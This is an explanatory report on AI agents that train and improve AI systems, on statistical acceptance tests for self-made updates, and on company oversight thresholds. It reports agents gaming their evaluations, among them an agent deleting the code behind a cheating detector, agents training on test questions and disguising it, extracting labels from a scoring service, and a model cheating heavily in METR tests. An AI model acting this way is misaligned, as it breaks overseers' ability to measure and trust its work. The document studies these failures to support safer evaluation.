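A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that provides the model's tools and selects its input at each step. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let agents rewrite this program while the model stayed fixed. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

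1. A program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the original agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and started making several attempts and having a model choose the best one.

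The best of many agents will score somewhat higher on the tasks used to choose it than on new ones, so it is fairer to test it on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, double the original agent's score, but the agent from the Polyglot run solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents had also become better at improving agents.

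People chose the model, the benchmarks and the rules for managing the archive. Later systems relax some of these constraints. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole branch of descendants is.

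Another run was meant to stop agents from pretending to use tools. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the program insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after only two rewrites by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. It still invented tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them.

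The researchers caught this, and the archive preserved the exact edit. They had also hidden the detection code from the agents, because agents cheated more often when they could see it. That evidently wasn't enough, since the agent could still change the markers the code relied on.

### Redesigning parts of the training process

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) had agents redesign three parts of AI development: the network's structure, the cleaning of its training text, and the reinforcement-learning rule. In each round, one agent read notes on earlier work, wrote a new design and ran an experiment, and another agent turned the results into lessons for later rounds. People supplied the starting code, the evaluation procedure and the initial reading, which for the network task was about 150 notes from 100 research papers.

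The network task concerned attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The computation it needs normally grows with the square of the text's length, so people have designed versions that need less. Over 1,773 rounds, the agents produced 105 designs that beat one of these versions, DeltaNet, in models with 340 million weights. The researchers then tested five of the 105 in models with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% over 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human design.

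Most of that gain was on the ten benchmarks that had guided the search. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those ten, but by only 0.25 on the six that the agents had not used. Another of the five designs did slightly worse than DeltaNet on those six. The agents therefore found real improvements, but smaller than the overall average suggests.

Data cleaning produced a larger gain. A model with 3 billion weights averaged 44.13% on 18 benchmarks after training on the cleaned text, compared with 40.17% after training on the original. For reinforcement learning, the agents redesigned the rule that compares each answer's reward with the group average. With the best new rule, a model with 14 billion weights scored 31.67% on AIME 2024, up from 20.00%. That is three or four more problems out of 30, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

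The agents relied heavily on what people gave them. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of the network designs to notes from human papers and 38.2% to the system's own earlier trials, and classed 10.1% as novel. Among the 105 successful designs, only 6.6% were novel. The researchers tested all these improvements on separate models, so the experiments don't show a loop in which a better model designs its own successor.

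### Ten hours and no starting code

Post-training is the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents could do it alone. Each agent received a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI training. It had to find its own data and write all the code. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the evaluation program or submitting a different model. The benchmark paired each of four base models, with up to 4 billion weights, with each of seven tests, making 28 tasks.

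Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent. The scores are percentages averaged over the four base models, and the overall average gives more weight to tests on which official post-training gains fewer points.

| Model | Overall | Function calling | Grade-school maths | Science questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
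| After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 5.0 |
| Official post-trained version | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 36.2 | 29.2 |

The agent tripled the base models' overall score, but adding a few examples to the prompt, without any training, achieved most of that gain. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, which both training and examples fix. The agent had a large advantage over examples only in function calling, where the model must write a precise command for another program. Some agents also beat the developers' own post-trained models on this task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's post-trained version. However, the agent trained the model only for this test, whereas Google trained it to be a general assistant.

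Agents can correct many of their own technical mistakes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job on about 203,000 examples that was 38% complete after almost six hours. The agent switched to 20,000 examples, supplied a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and raised the programming score from 0% to 37.3%. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent whose first model copied its instructions and answered none of 20 science questions correctly. The agent changed the format of the training data, and the final model scored 30.13% on the full test. Errors like these are easy to catch because the program crashes or the score is zero.

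Agents have improved since then. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported better results than earlier automated systems on all four base models. On Gemma-3-4B it scored 35.66, while the best earlier system, ANDES, which creates its own training data, scored 31.91. These figures cover one base model, so they aren't directly comparable with the 23.2 above. Earlier systems mostly improved the software around the model, but *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates practice tasks from which a model can learn to do post-training itself.

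### How agents broke the rules

In early trials of PostTrainBench, one agent edited the evaluation program to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues then made the instructions stricter and used a language model to inspect the code and data from every run. Flagged runs received only the base model's score.

Agents still cheated. When the researchers extended the evaluation to more agents, the inspections produced 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model and said so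 in its notes.

Some violations may have been mistakes. The function-calling test is available online in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently without realising that it contained the test questions. In another run, the same agent noted early on that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's service, then did so more than four hours later. The rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. Developers should enforce such rules in software, because an agent may lose access to its instructions during a long run.

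The highest-scoring agent, Opus 4.6, also received the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and received no flags, which makes this less clear. The researchers also acknowledge that the inspecting model may have missed some violations and flagged runs that broke no rules.

### A training campaign lasting several weeks

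In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more computing power and a much better starting point. Their system at Amazon post-trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for NVIDIA's public logic-puzzle contest. By 1 June 2026 it had scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

People had prepared and checked a complete training setup, which already scored 0.80. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from fresh copies of it. One left it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change to the data or the training. Another agent read the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round, under rules it could not edit. In an earlier version, the agents had separate jobs, as in a human research team, and built on one another's unfinished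 work. That version failed because errors and random variation accumulated.

The agents had two measures of success, an internal test and the contest's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's weakest subject, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. For round 4, the planning agent switched to asking for changes that might improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered internal scores, such as rebalancing the subjects in the training data. These changes improved the leaderboard score.

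The agents recognised that their internal test had become misleading, and worked out where the problem arose and what to do about it. Shi and colleagues see this as a discovery by the system, which is partly right, but people had anticipated the problem in general terms. The fixed rules already told the planning agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best round.

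The system also checked the leaderboard after every round, so its final score isn't a fully independent test. The evidence comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results to compare with, so those runs show only that the process can finish at that size.

### Nine agents against two researchers

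Claude agents did far better than human researchers in a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to find a better way to train a strong model (Qwen3-4B-Base) on labels from a weaker one (a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion weights). The models had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The score was again the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieved.

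Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents shared findings on a forum and code through a separate storage system. The work cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. They also only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. Still, 0.97 is far higher than 0.23, and few laboratories could assign nine researchers to one question for the same price.

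People still chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and wrote the baseline code. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, and made slower progress. But a detailed workflow made the results worse, because it made the agents run full experiments before checking whether an idea was plausible.

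One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, shows how such training can work. It estimates how reliable the weak model's label is for a particular kind of example, then combines this with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule:

odds that A is better = (odds from the weak label) × (odds from the strong model)

Suppose the weak model prefers reply A and is right on about 60% of such examples, while the untrained strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. The odds for A are then (60/40) × (20/80) = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%, so the method changes the label to favour B. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the correction with the improved model.

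Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, with Anthropic's training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the strong model gave B only a 52% chance, the odds for A would be 1.38 and the label would not change.

The Decoder reported in a headline that the results "vanished in production". That is accurate for this method, but the researchers didn't test the top method, which had scored 0.97, in production. They also tried only one way of asking the model for its preference, and they suspect a better way might have worked. The top method did carry over to other tasks at the original model sizes, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder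 Jack Clark. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had expected. They could submit predictions to a scoring service without limit, so some changed one prediction at a time and learned the true label from whether the score rose. Another agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see which were correct, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak teacher.

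Wen and colleagues tried to block these tricks, but the agents found new ones. A limit on submissions helped only if it was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, and that the hard part of such research is now designing a good measure of success. Chen and colleagues later scored their agents on several tests at once.

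### What the companies say about their own research

AI companies also use agents in their own research, but the figures they publish come from their own measurements. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of its research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. If that work had once taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is rough because supervision takes time and Claude also helps with other work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its risk report that August, similarly considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

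Human review is one reason for the difference between work done and time saved. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, checking that code has become the main bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing and checking code each take half of a project's time, even instant writing can only make the project twice as fast. Developers could go faster by checking less, but they would catch fewer of the agents' mistakes.

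OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, so the success rate partly measures how well people and agents work together.

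OpenAI also counted 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, and doesn't mean that the agents could replace three researchers. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

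### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions with no score to raise. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

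Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The reviewers had also worked on the same questions, so they were well informed but may have been demanding. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on one of the questions, so the problem wasn't limited to the Claude model used in the main tests.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent could discard a bad idea within hours because its score was low. In open-ended research, an agent has to judge for itself whether an experiment answers the question, even if the code runs without errors. Kirgis and colleagues also read the complete records of the agents' work and found that the agents had sometimes violated their instructions, which someone who read only the finished papers might have missed.

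## How can a self-made update be tested before it replaces the model?

An acceptance test decides whether an updated model replaces the current one. In AlphaGo Zero, this was a match against the best earlier version. Language models do too many different things for one contest to test them all, and agents that run the training sometimes inflate their own results. Also, if a training loop proposes enough useless updates, one will eventually score well by chance.

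### The steps of the test

1. Freeze both versions. The tester saves exact copies of the current model and the candidate, and fixes the scoring rule and the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Run both on problems the loop has never seen, whether for training or for choosing among candidates.
3. Test separately for lost abilities and changed conduct, such as weaker refusals or more cheating.
4. Accept the candidate if the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise keep the current model, even if the candidate scored slightly higher.
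5. Keep the old version, so that it can return if a fault appears later (rollback).

*SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that updates both an agent's model and the prompts, skills and runtime constraints around it. The system stores each accepted edit to the prompts, skills or constraints, along with the evidence for the edit and the information needed to undo it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends canary deployment, in which a few users get the new version first.

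The candidate must not be able to change the test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the scoring program, the test data and the record of past attempts out of the candidate's reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also puts its safeguards out of reach, and scans the records of test runs for reward hacking. Hiding the test isn't enough, because one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents disabled a detector it couldn't see.

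A passing result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Wu and colleagues distinguish between testing a trained model and testing the procedure that trained it, which would require running the procedure many times. One good update is therefore weak evidence that the next can be trusted without testing.

### Gains that hide losses

A loop often designs an update to fix particular failures, so it is tempting to test the update on those. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split the overall change in score into two parts:

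overall change = *Z* × (average change on failed tasks) + (1 − *Z*) × (average change on solved tasks)

*Z* is the share of tasks that the current agent fails. If *Z* is 20% and an update fixes 30% of those failures, the overall score rises by 6 points. But if the update also breaks 7.5% of the tasks the agent used to solve, the overall score doesn't change, and a test on the old failures alone would show only the improvement.

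Their rule therefore requires a large enough gain on tasks the current agent fails and a small enough change, up or down, on tasks it solves. The tester has to collect new reference results after every accepted update, because the new agent fails different tasks. The rule also limits how far the agent can improve. Once an agent fails only 2% of its tasks, fixing all of them adds 2 points, which can't offset the worst case the rule allows, a 3% loss on the other 98%. Measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst allows further progress, but as the gains shrink, confirming them can take more testing.

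A model's average score can also hide a rare but serious change in its behavior. If the model leaks a password once in 1,000 attempts, the average barely moves, and a test with 100 attempts has a 90% chance of missing the fault. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a leak to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Behavior therefore needs its own tests and pass marks, and these tests may need more attempts than tests of ability.

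### Why the same problems should go to both versions

In a paired comparison, the current model and the updated one answer the same problems, so neither has the luck of getting easier ones. The tester looks only at the problems that exactly one of them got right. Fan and colleagues also gave both models the same random seeds when they tested weight edits.

Testing the old and new models on the same problems makes it easier to tell a real gain from luck. An old model might get 70% of problems right and a new one 73%. If each answered a different set of 1,000 problems, the uncertainty in the difference (one standard error) would be about 2.0 points, so the 3-point gain could easily be luck. If both answered the same 1,000, with only the new model right on 40 and only the old model right on 10, the uncertainty would fall to 0.7 points. If neither model were better, each of these 50 disagreements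 would be equally likely to favour either one, and 40 or more would favour the new model about once in 84,000 tests. Without this pairing, the same precision would take about eight times as many problems. Pairing helps most when the two versions mostly agree, as they often do after a single round of training.

Wu and colleagues used such a test on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. In each round, they trained three copies of the current network with different settings, chose the copy that did best on one set of images, and compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from another set.

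| | Gain on the images used for choosing | Only the new version right | Only the old version right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11.7 points | 3,941 | 954 | Accept |
| Round 2 | 0.4 points | 401 | 405 | Reject |

The small gain in round 2 disappeared on images that had not been used to make the choice. Each comparison took about 32 seconds of computation, after more than an hour of training. This was a single run with two decisions, so it shows the procedure works in practice but not how often its decisions are wrong.

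### Twenty chances to be lucky

A test that passes 5% of useless updates seems strict, but the errors add up. If a loop submits 20 useless updates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64

If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless changes, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99% after 100 independent attempts. Many systems use a much weaker rule and keep any change that raises the score. If ties are rare, a useless change will do that by luck nearly half the time.

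*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the damage from keeping every edit that raises an agent's score on a reused set of problems. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, working mainly on school mathematics. Their weights stayed fixed while another model proposed edits to their instructions. When no real improvement was available, agents that kept every edit with a higher score on the same 40 problems accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no gain, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points.

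Fresh test problems for each attempt prevent the loop from gradually fitting its proposals to the test. They don't change the 64%, which assumes that every attempt is a fair test. For that, the pass mark has to become stricter. With 20 planned attempts, the tester can allow each a 0.25% chance of a false pass, which keeps the total at or below 5%. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, Wu and colleagues suggest allowing attempt *k* a chance of

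0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

That is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These add up to no more than 5%, however long the loop runs. Failed attempts count too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

### A test that allows peeking

Testers also want to check the results while a test is running so they can stop early. If they stop an ordinary test as soon as the results look favourable, a useless update has more chances to pass. A sequential test stays valid however often they check.

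The test in *PACE* works like a bet. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes half of what it has on the new version each time the two versions disagree. The money grows by half if the new version is right and shrinks by half if the old one is. If neither version is better, both outcomes are equally likely, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The tester therefore accepts the update once the money reaches 20 units and rejects it if the problems run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5<sup>8</sup> is 25.6. A stricter test has a higher target, which under the schedule above would be 2,200 units on the tenth attempt.

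When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, this test accepted only that improvement in all five runs with each of two models. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the looser rule of keeping any proposal that scores higher. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, the test gained 14 points on average and the looser rule gained 18.

The test misses some gains because of the size of its bets. If it bets half its money each time, the total tends to grow only when the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements, so a better model that wins 60% of them will usually fail. A test with smaller bets can detect such a model but needs more problems.

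The "anytime-valid" guarantee covers only repeated looks at one candidate, so testing 20 useless candidates could still have up to a 64% chance of producing at least one false pass. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limit, and also reuses the same 40 problems, relying on experiments rather than a proof to support the claim that the reuse does little harm.

### What caution costs

The schedule that Wu and colleagues propose covers the whole run, but stricter tests reject more good updates. In one of their calculations, a test limited to 512 comparisons detected a small real gain 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level for the tenth attempt.

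They also simulated thousands of runs of 40 rounds each. In one task, choosing settings for a numerical program, a quick check with eight problems accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of runs. The strict schedule accepted none and gave a slightly better final result, but used almost nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate did as well with fewer comparisons. In four other simulations, the strict schedule accepted fewer useless or harmful updates than the ordinary test but ended with worse results. Nearly all the bad updates it kept out would have made no difference, so rejecting them didn't make up for the good updates it also rejected.

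Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than their predecessor by more than a chosen tolerance. Each acceptance allows a looser test later, and problems the loop has already used count for less. They tested TRUST on agents that edit their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows, using two models and three sets of tasks. Updates with no real gain made up 2.78% of those accepted, compared with 45.59% when the agents kept any update that scored higher. TRUST also led to higher final scores than the stricter statistical tests did.

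This looks like a better compromise for long runs, but the proof holds only if the correction for reused problems is at least as large as the real bias, which a tester can't observe directly. Small tolerated losses can also accumulate. With a tolerance of one point, ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would lower the score by 9 points, even though none of them would count as an error. Researchers who study updates to medical prediction software call this bio-creep. Comparing each candidate with the original model as well as the current one would reveal it.

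*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a larger system built around such a test, in which agents record every decision and the error allowance it used. On 52 software problems, one strong model solved four more with the full set of methods, and another solved five more. But the live runs left out the statistical test for edits to the agent because it took too long, so the gains don't show whether that test works. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent generates its own data and tests.

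### Why not demand a proof?

Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) sets a much higher standard. The program it describes changes its own code only after proving that making the change is more useful than keeping the current code and searching for a better change. The program can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber shows that such changes are optimal, within the limits of what can be proved.

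A proof of this kind needs a formal description of the program and its environment. No set of axioms describes future user requests, and nobody can derive from billions of weights how well a model will answer them. Probabilities can express the uncertainty, as Wu and colleagues point out, but someone still has to supply a correct probabilistic model and find the proof. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. But developers regularly adopt useful changes on evidence well short of proof, and a Gödel machine would have to reject most of them.

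Statistical tests make those changes possible but occasionally lead to mistakes. The result applies only to the kind of problems in the test, and the program must not be able to rewrite the test. A Gödel machine, by contrast, could rewrite its own proof searcher if it proved that doing so was worthwhile.

### Warning signs during training

A model can deteriorate long before the acceptance test at the end of a round, so developers can watch for several signs of this during training.

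| Sign | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | The model is learning to earn the reward without doing the task | It needs problems with trustworthy answers |
| Sudden drift from the starting model | A collapse, as in majority-vote training on DAPO | Successful training also changes the model |
| Shrinking diversity | The loop is running out of new material | In R-Zero, longer questions made variety seem to recover |
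| Odd answer lengths | Rewards that favour very short or repetitive answers | Harder problems can need longer answers, and a model can cheat at normal length |

A held-out test is the most reliable check because it measures the intended task. It also makes early stopping possible in majority-vote training. Checks that need no answer key are easy to monitor, but their results are better reasons to pause and run a held-out test than to accept or reject a model.

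### A decline with little warning

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a decline that even the first sign, a gap between reward and success rate, would not have revealed. Lin, a researcher at Meta, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on programming problems, rewarding code that passed an automatic grader. In one long run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The reward was the success rate itself, so no gap opened between them. The grader was an outside check, but it did not prevent the collapse.

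Lin then ran chains of ten 20-step training periods, each starting from a model produced in the previous period. On average, 78% of the fall from a period's peak happened in a single step, so a warning based on averages over several steps would come too late.

Lin tried several remedies for collapse. Penalties for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it, and in a short trial the models with penalties ended up worse than the one without. CARE, a control program, used each finished period to determine how the next would run. Early stopping ended each period about three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked, and carried the best version forward. GRPO, a widely used training rule, adjusts each answer's reward by comparing it with the rewards of other answers in its group. These are the average success rates at the end of the chains, in percent.

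| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| With CARE | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| With early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| GRPO | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7 | 20.4 |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0 |

None of these methods reliably stopped the decline. GRPO left the average drop within a period almost unchanged, at about 17 points. One chain that combined GRPO with early stopping stayed at 33–34% through the ninth period but ended the tenth at zero. On average, every method left the 7-billion-parameter model below the 25.0% it scored before training.

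It is less clear how much ability the models had really lost. After five periods of basic training, the larger model averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out problems but 41.5% on another. Lin cautions against comparing the two sets but doesn't explain why the difference is so large. Each average also comes from only three to five chains.

The experiment gives developers a strong reason to save versions often. When Lin started a new 20-step period from the version at step 50 of the long run, it ended at 81%, while one started from the version at step 150 ended at zero. These were single trials, but a developer who had kept only the latest version would have had no good version to return to.

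### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Even a well-designed comparison needs a rule for scoring each attempt. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

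Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks and normally counts an attempt as a failure if it exploits a loophole. Research & Development World reports the results under each scoring rule.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
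| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting those attempts as failures may understate what the model could do honestly, since it might have succeeded without cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon varies by a factor of more than 20 on the same set of attempts, depending on how cheating is scored, so adding more test problems wouldn't settle whether it is an improvement. If the current model had a time horizon of 12 hours, the scoring rule alone would decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed. Fixing the rule in advance stops a developer from choosing the most flattering figure. For a self-training loop, it is safer to count cheating as failure and to treat any increase in cheating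 as a separate reason to reject the update. Any cheating that the detector misses would still count as success.

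## What human oversight is still required, and who requires it?

Running an acceptance test doesn't settle what it should measure, what counts as cheating, or what to do with a model that fails. At the leading AI companies, people still make those decisions, mostly because the companies have committed to it. Laws in California and the European Union are less demanding. They mainly require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them, and they don't require a person to approve each update a model makes to itself.

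### What people can hand over

Grading single answers is the easiest job for people to hand over, provided there is a reliable checker, such as Lean for formal proofs. Routine experiments are the next easiest, since agents already run them well when people supply a working setup and a clear score. Developers still decide what the work is for and judge how much damage it could do.

| Decision | What software or agents can do | What people still do |
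|---|---|---|
| Grading an answer | Run code, check a proof, compare with a key | Check the checker, and grade where no reliable one exists |
| Routine experiments | Write code, train variants, compare scores | Supply the task and the score |
| Goal and reward | Suggest problems and measures | Decide what counts as success |
| Limits of a run | Enforce limits on tools, network access and computing time | Choose the limits |
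| Continuing a run | Pause it when an alarm goes off | Decide whether it may resume |
| Release | Run the tests | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Letting an agent control its own goal and reward is risky because the agent can then raise its score without doing better work, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

Software can safely have more power to stop a training run than to restart one. An unnecessary stop wastes time and money, while an unwise restart could cause irreversible damage. OpenAI has proposed such an arrangement, in which a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

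### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this in one of two ways:

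- the model is a research scientist of superhuman ability, or
- it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

At the High capability level, the only safeguard OpenAI lists for self-improvement is strong security controls. For cybersecurity at the same level, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

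OpenAI calls the second sign of the Critical level a lagging indicator, and the lag could be harmful. If research ran at five times its 2024 pace for three months before anyone confirmed it, the models would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

Other developers set their thresholds at a lower speed. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its research had not yet doubled in speed. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold at about twice the rate of progress of 2020 to 2024, and another for a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists later versions of both documents: version 3.3 of Anthropic's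 policy, from May 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April.

Human oversight also limits how fast research can go, as the bottleneck in checking code shows. If people still did a quarter of the original work, a company could become at most four times as fast, which is below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold. This limit is a safety advantage of human approval, but it also gives a company in a race a reason to require less approval.

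All these thresholds depend on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which outsiders can't easily check. The company that makes the estimate also decides how to respond to it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), internal safety leaders advise the company's leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient. Leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to acknowledge this publicly and to check that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

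The only Critical finding so far concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company added stricter safeguards and went ahead with a release. A Critical finding can therefore lead to tougher conditions without a long halt, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The thresholds may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

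### Safety cases

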